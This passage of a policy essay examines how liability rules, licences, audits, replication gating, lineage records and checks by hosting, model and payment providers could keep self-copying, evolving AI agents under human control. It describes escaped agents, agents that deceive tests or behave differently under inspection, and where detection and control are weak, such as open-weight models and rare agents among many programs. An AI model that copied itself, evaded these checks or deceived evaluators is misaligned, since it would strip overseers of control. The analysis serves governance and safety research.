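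Weil also wants companies to carry liability insurance, with more coverage required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to approve each risky deployment, and a company that could neither afford coverage nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not go ahead. The insurance would pay damages that a company with few assets could not, up to the limit of the policy. Weil rejects the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required American nuclear operators to buy insurance but capped their liability. He thinks AI companies should face the cost of the largest disasters because nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make very capable systems safe.

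Weil concedes that the scheme fails if disasters come without smaller accidents first, and that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Selection would make the second problem worse by favoring systems that rarely fail in small ways, since these would cost their owners little in damages, even if they could one day fail disastrously. Weil would award punitive damages only if the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This condition is sensible, but it requires a court to understand why the system failed.

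### Harm that nobody can trace

Strict liability can also favour systems whose harm is hard to trace. Suppose a third system, C, earns 100 and causes 30 of harm, as A does, but its victims can identify the cause only one time in five. C's owner expects to pay 6 and keep 94, while A's owner keeps 70 under full liability. C is therefore more profitable than A or B, even though the same liability rule applies to both A and C.

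Liability does not reach every cause of harm. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, carelessly releases a system that injures someone. No court would make Meta pay, although its decision increased the competitive pressure on which Hendrycks's argument depends. A business that slowly became unable to replace an agent it had chosen would also have little to sue over.

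Self-copying agents are even harder to control through liability. Victims may be unable to find whoever released them, or that person may be unable to pay damages, as a student might be. The threat of a lawsuit might deter some releases, but once an agent pays for its own server, a judgment against its former owner does not reduce the number of copies it makes. Controlling those copies would require direct limits on copying.

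### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises liability rules for defective products and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court will presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence it has to disclose. It will also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions should reduce the advantage of a system like C.

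The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses their AI agent makes. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke in. OpenAI might also have argued that a model under test was neither on the market nor in service.

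A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could cover many of the surprising AI failures that people fear most. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, though a company that substantially modifies a product and sells it counts as the manufacturer.

If victims can't get compensation because the liable company is insolvent or no one is liable, member states may use or set up a compensation scheme, preferably without public money. This would help victims but would do nothing against harmful systems unless contributions were higher for riskier systems. A flat levy on A and B, for example, would leave A 10 ahead.

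A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI. The European Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A year later, the incidents with escaped agents had revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) asks who should be responsible for harm during testing. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

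American politicians have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI harms. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For harms covered by that protection, the share that system A's owner pays would fall to zero.

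### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The table draws on the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on two summaries by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

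| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing needed before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

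None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. They mainly penalise companies for hiding information, making false statements or breaking their own rules. A company may weaken its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Publication still helps customers, insurers and courts tell careful companies from careless ones. Without that information, they could hardly reward care.

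The fines are small. At the rate Parekh reported, $81 billion a year, Anthropic earns $1 million in about six and a half minutes. Victims cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law. Only California's attorney general can seek fines under that state's law, though the law leaves existing legal claims intact.

The laws also don't cover an agent's prompts and surrounding software, the parts that change fastest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. All three laws define catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which excludes harm that builds up over years of dependence. Loss of control by itself counts as a critical incident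 only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Licences and audits

A licence can change selection far more than a small fine can, because an unlicensed system has no legal customers. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Hendrycks suggests copying the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new aircraft designs before they enter service, approves later changes, and revises its rules after accidents.

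The filings in New York and Illinois look a little like licences, since a large developer can't operate legally without one. But developers have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than proof of safety, and the penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessments.

A regulator could license developers, agents or both. Developers are easier to license because there are few of them. Licensing each agent would also cover its prompts and software, but the regulator would have to check systems whose instructions may change quickly. As a compromise, it could approve an agent for particular work and powers, and require a new approval only when a change goes beyond those limits.

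Illinois's audits provide some outside checking, but the auditor examines whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so lenient auditors may win more business. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to another agency. A regulator could remove this selection pressure by assigning auditors itself.

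### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes changing incentives both within AI systems and between the companies that build them. He says developers should reward what they really want during training, which is difficult. He gives the example of a Paris dog that got a steak for saving a child from the Seine in 1908 and soon began pushing children in to rescue them. Because any one measure can fail like this, he would combine several, including tools that inspect a model's internal workings and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions.

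Hendrycks also proposes an AI "Leviathan", a group of AI agents that work together, with human help, to stop any one agent from taking over. He recognises that the agents might collude against people, and that the group would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined. He would make the agents depend on people to propagate, but expects evolutionary pressure to wear that dependence away.

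Hendrycks's main remedy for companies and governments is cooperation to "extinguish competitive pressures". Goodwill may not be enough, as the example of A and B shows. If two companies agree to sell only B, each gives up 10, and either could gain 10 by secretly returning to A. The agreement holds only if the expected penalty for breaking it is more than 10, so if half of breaches are detected, the penalty must exceed 20. Governments can impose such penalties, and Hendrycks cites treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. Weil adds that companies may need exemptions from antitrust law before they can cooperate to slow a race.

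Hendrycks suggests not giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and not building systems that would deserve them. Rights could stop people from switching off or replacing dangerous systems, so people would lose influence over which systems spread.

### Would companies escape the rules?

A developer might move to a country with weaker laws, but moving helps less if the rules depend on where a company sells, as they do under the EU's directive. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, in some cases, the company that handles distribution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. The federal government may still challenge these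 laws, since a presidential order tells agencies to oppose state AI laws considered too burdensome.

Controlling sales does not affect someone who downloads a model for free, or a company whose systems harm people in countries where it has no assets. Weil thinks it would help if the United States and China agreed by treaty to enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts this is feasible.

Rules may also protect big companies from competition, because start-ups can less easily afford insurance, lawyers and audits. To limit this effect, the state laws place their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. But legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. Insurance requirements tied to a system's capabilities would cover such developers better than a revenue threshold, though they would make it harder for start-ups with the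 most dangerous systems to enter the market.

Medicines show how the extra burden of approval before sale can prevent harm. Around 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety, while other countries allowed its sale and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. The comparison favours requiring approval, but a drug, unlike an AI agent, stays the same once it is approved.

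An objection that is harder to answer is that tests favour systems that merely pass them, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. Aviation suggests that approval can work when regulators keep learning afterwards. Hendrycks cites a 95 percent fall in US commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. Regulation doesn't explain the whole fall, since aircraft and training also improved. Approval has also failed. The FAA let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

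Liability is a partial remedy because it depends on what a system does after testing. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and the scandal cost the company more than $30 billion. An owner who expects to pay for failures in use has less to gain from a system that performs well only under inspection. Regulators can add to this pressure by testing agents unannounced during ordinary work and withdrawing approval from those that behave differently than they did under inspection.

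## Can limits on copying keep AI reproduction under human control?

Unlike liability, limits on copying take effect before self-copying agents have done any harm. They matter to both sides of the debate over domestication, because people direct selection among AI agents only as long as they decide which agents reproduce.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about AI copying outside a sandbox, but they do not want to end the use of evolution in AI research. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from Steels's academy in Flanders, describes evolution inside a closed sandbox as a useful way to find solutions that people would not easily find themselves. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three name two thresholds that AI has not yet crossed: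 people still have to maintain AI systems, and deployment policies still limit open-ended evolution. The policies are the weaker barrier, since a company can quickly change its own.

### Approving copies, tracking variants and testing for deception

In the abstract that The Living Library reprints, Müller and his co-authors propose to "gate replication", to treat model variants as genetic material, and to change selection pressures so that they no longer favor deception and loss of control.

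Gating means that a person must approve before an AI system deploys itself or sets itself up on a new machine. Approving each copy separately would be impractical. OpenAI has run roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single problem, and at one minute each, approving them would have taken one person about four working weeks. A workable approval would have to cover a batch and state how many copies the agent may make, where they may run, when they must stop and whether they may copy themselves. In Palisade's demonstration across three continents, the researchers gave one instruction and each copy passed it on, so a single approval with no limit on generations could cover any number of them.

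The proposal about genetic material covers the adapters and merges that developers use to change a model. An adapter is a file that adjusts a model's behaviour without replacing its main weights, and a merge combines the weights of several models. Müller and his co-authors want records of where these came from, and a review of them. They compare AI systems that borrow such components with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A family tree showing only which model descended from which would miss this borrowing. Good records would let investigators find the registered systems that use a dangerous adapter, but wouldn't stop it from spreading.

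The three recommend routine tests to make deception a disadvantage. The tests need not be perfect. Suppose a deceptive agent leaves 5 percent more copies per generation than an honest one. If tests find and remove more than about 4.8 percent of deceptive agents in each generation, deception becomes a disadvantage. That rate is hard to keep up, because the remaining deceptive agents will increasingly be ones the tests miss.

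### Measuring whether a system can evolve

The evolvability risk assessment that Rana and Singh proposed in July 2026 is meant to show when an AI deployment needs controls like these. The two researchers, from the Indian Council of Medical Research, would look for five properties:

1. The system creates copies or new instances of itself autonomously.
2. Its prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist and can pass to later versions.
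3. It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions, fine-tuning, merging models or making new tools.
4. Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, or success at surviving or evading control.
5. It can act on its surroundings through browsers, command lines, cloud computing, robots or an institution's procedures.

They illustrate the urgency of this with Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent refine its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. The agent can combine these changes with updates to the underlying model. An evaluation done before the run would therefore describe an agent that has since changed.

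Three systems from earlier experiments show why an assessor should look at all five properties together:

| Property | Arithmetic market | Darwin Gödel Machine | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | Made by the researchers' software | Made by the researchers' software | Made by the worm itself |
| What passes on | Prompts | Code | The worm's program |
| Variation | Claude rewrites the prompts | A language model rewrites the code | No inherited improvements known |
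| Selection | Profit | Coding tests | Success at entering machines |
| Access | None beyond the simulation | A sandbox | An isolated test network |

The market and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve but have no way to spread, and the worm, which does spread, is not known to evolve. A system that both evolved and spread on the open internet would be much more worrying than any of these three.

The checklist alone would cover too many agents. A commercial agent that saves notes, edits its own instructions, browses the web and competes for customers already has most of the five properties, even if it never copies itself. Rana and Singh therefore add conditions for release. An agent may not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, and an independent party must log its high-risk actions. Developers must run preplanned shutdown tests to check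 that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. Each variant must carry a digital signature that its developer can revoke, so that other services can recognise it and refuse it later.

For high-impact systems, developers would also keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. These records could be sensitive, since a hospital agent's memory, for example, may contain patients' details.

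An auditor could check most of these conditions with a yes or no. However, Rana and Singh give no figure for how many copies, or how much change, should require a new review. Without one, a developer could pass the assessment once and then let the agent change gradually over hundreds of small edits.

### Where people can check for copying

An agent needs a machine to run on and a model to do its thinking, and it often needs money for both. Each of these gives someone a chance to notice a copy or refuse to serve it:

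| Who checks | What they can see | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Who rents a server, how much it computes, how often it calls a language model | The program's purpose, and machines outside their business |
| Model providers | The requests that agents send to their models | Agents running on other companies' models or public ones |
| Payment services | Account holders and transactions | Agents that cost nothing to run or use other forms of payment |
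| Services that ask agents for identification | Whether an agent is registered and who answers for it | Agents that never use those services |

Hosting companies can have trouble picking out unsupervised self-copying agents if the agents are rare. Suppose the companies run a million programs that use language models, and 100 of these are such agents. A detector that catches 95 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other programs would flag about 10,100 programs, of which 95 would be agents. The companies would have to investigate about 106 programs for each agent they found, or cut off thousands of innocent customers.

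Model providers have a stronger position against agents that copy only their text files, because a provider can cut off every copy that uses its model. Providers can also see the agent's requests to the model, which a host usually cannot. But many legitimate agents start helpers or move between servers, so a request to set up a new instance is weak evidence of a problem. A provider would learn more from the agent's activity over time, such as whether anyone still gives it work.

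Payment services can ask for proof of identity, and every model that the UK's AI Security Institute tested for *RepliBench* failed a bank-style identity check. Such checks stop an agent from opening an account in its own name. They do little when an agent spends from its owner's account, because the payments look to the bank like those of an ordinary customer.

Identifiers let a website or another agent see who is responsible for an agent. If enough services require them, unregistered agents also stand out. In July 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a draft that would recommend such safeguards. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft covers identity authentication and access control when agents interact with each other or with external tools.

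All of these checks are weakest against open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending requests to a provider. If they own the hardware, no hosting company is involved either. The household devices in Zhou and Freeman's scenario would present both problems, leaving device makers, internet providers and owners to notice any copying.

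The last reliable point of control over an open-weight model is therefore the decision to publish it, which nobody can reverse. Before publishing, a developer could let outside researchers test how well the model copies itself, in line with the staged releases that Müller and his co-authors recommend. Publication also helps defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and use them. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) adds that experts warn of unauthorised modification and distribution. Limits on publication would be easier to justify for models that have been shown in tests to copy themselves than for open models in general.

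### Red lines, regulations and company policies

The clearest international statement against uncontrolled copying came from scientists who met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for AI systems to be incapable of copying or improving themselves unless people expressly agree to it and help. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so it would also apply to an AI that designed its own successor.

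The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. The burden would be on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the line.

The Beijing line is strict because it covers what a system is *able* to do. In Pan and colleagues' tests, 11 of 32 systems set up a working copy of themselves when told to. If those systems could do the same without approval, they have already crossed the line, even if they never try. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead lists "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as a behaviour that red lines should rule out. A model that can copy itself can still comply with that rule, but a regulator may learn of a violation only once the copies exist.

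The Beijing statement has no legal force, but *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about it at a meeting on the second day. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes a recommendation from an earlier dialogue that crossing a red line should lead to immediate termination of the system and all its copies. Governments could do that only if they knew where the copies were, so lineage records would be useful here too.

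European rules treat self-copying as a risk to assess. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a possible source of systemic risk. Under the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models and should consider self-replication among the relevant capabilities. A company can follow the code and still release a model that can copy itself if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

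China's 2024 AI safety framework listed self-replication as one way people might lose control of AI, and the 2025 version put more emphasis on preventing systems from escaping human control. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that three government agencies issued joint guidelines for AI agents in May. The national standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), has since ordered work on a mandatory standard for the basic safety of agent applications. That standard could include limits on copying, whereas the July draft on interactions would affect copying mainly by requiring agents to identify themselves.

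Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication less weight as a separate trigger in their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a threshold for stronger protections. In October 2024, the company replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous work in general, which triggered further evaluation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed autonomous replication as a risk to research, outside the categories whose thresholds require safeguards. Both changes came before Claude models improved from 6 to 81 percent in Palisade's tests. That improvement is a good reason to bring back a specific threshold, though a company would also have to decide what to do when a model reached it.

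### How much precaution is justified

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want regulation before anyone can show that uncontrolled evolution is close. They argue that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that AI companies disclose little and that advances in AI can speed up further advances, so nobody should be very confident about how much time is left. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, also used the precautionary principle to argue for international red lines at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit.

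Boudry thinks the principle is biased against new technology, because it counts the harm a technology might do but not the harm of going without it. He blames it for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented. He also blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the COVID pandemic, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although Boudry says the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused.

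Boudry doesn't reject precaution in every case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts something like an "anti-catastrophe principle" for severe and irreversible risks, and Boudry takes this seriously. But he questions whose forecasts should count. He thinks predicting superintelligence requires understanding what it means for a system to have goals, which psychologists and biologists are more likely to understand than AI engineers. This objection is weaker against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists.

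Basing decisions on the worst possible outcome also gives no clear answer when every choice has a terrible worst case. Boudry expects that people will need tame AI systems to hunt down feral ones. If strict rules delayed those tame systems, an expert could describe a catastrophe caused by the delay.

A narrow ban on releasing self-replicating agents avoids most of this dispute, and Boudry supports one. If the ban cost $1 billion a year in lost benefits, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would justify it as long as it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. If halting all advanced AI cost $500 billion a year, the halt would have to reduce that chance by 50 points. These figures are illustrative, but the narrow ban would probably cost little, because few legitimate businesses need agents that copy themselves across the internet without supervision.

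### What partial compliance can achieve

Even if most people obey a ban, someone may still break it, as Boudry himself finds plausible. If the agents that person releases each produce more than one working copy on average, a single release could start a lasting population.

Reducing the number of releases lowers the chance that a lineage lasts, but not always in proportion. A lineage whose agents leave an average of 1.1 copies each has about a 9 percent chance of lasting, so with 100 independent releases, at least one lineage is almost certain to last. A ban that prevents 90 of those releases lowers the chance to 61 percent, and one that prevents 99 lowers it to 9 percent. Preventing the last few releases therefore reduces the chance far more than preventing the first few dozen.

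Checks on machines can do better because they reduce the spread of every lineage at once. Suppose agents try machines at random, and a share c of those machines reliably refuse them. An agent that would have left R copies then leaves R(1 − c), and the population shrinks if

c > 1 − 1/R

Vaccination programmes use the same formula. Protecting about 9 percent of machines is enough to stop growth when R is 1.1, but the figure rises to a third when R is 1.5 and two-thirds when R is 3. These shares apply to the machines that agents can reach. Real agents would not be spread evenly, so protection in one country or one company's data centres might leave a population growing somewhere else.

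Cadotte (2026) shows in *Evolutionary AI Control* that even if every escaped lineage dies out, the expected number of unauthorised copies can keep rising when a growing authorised population keeps producing them. Suppose companies run 100 million agents and one in 100,000 escapes per generation, which makes 1,000 escapes. If each escaped agent leaves half a copy on average, the number at large settles at 2,000. With a billion agents and the same safeguards, it settles at 20,000. An escape rate that is acceptable for one company's agents could therefore become unacceptable as the industry grows.

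A single uncontrolled population would defeat the absolute control that Müller and his co-authors want, and it could keep evolving. To dominate people, it would also need the computing power and income to grow. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services can limit both without universal agreement, especially while the most capable models run only on their developers' servers. They would have less influence over agents that could do the same work with public models on household devices.
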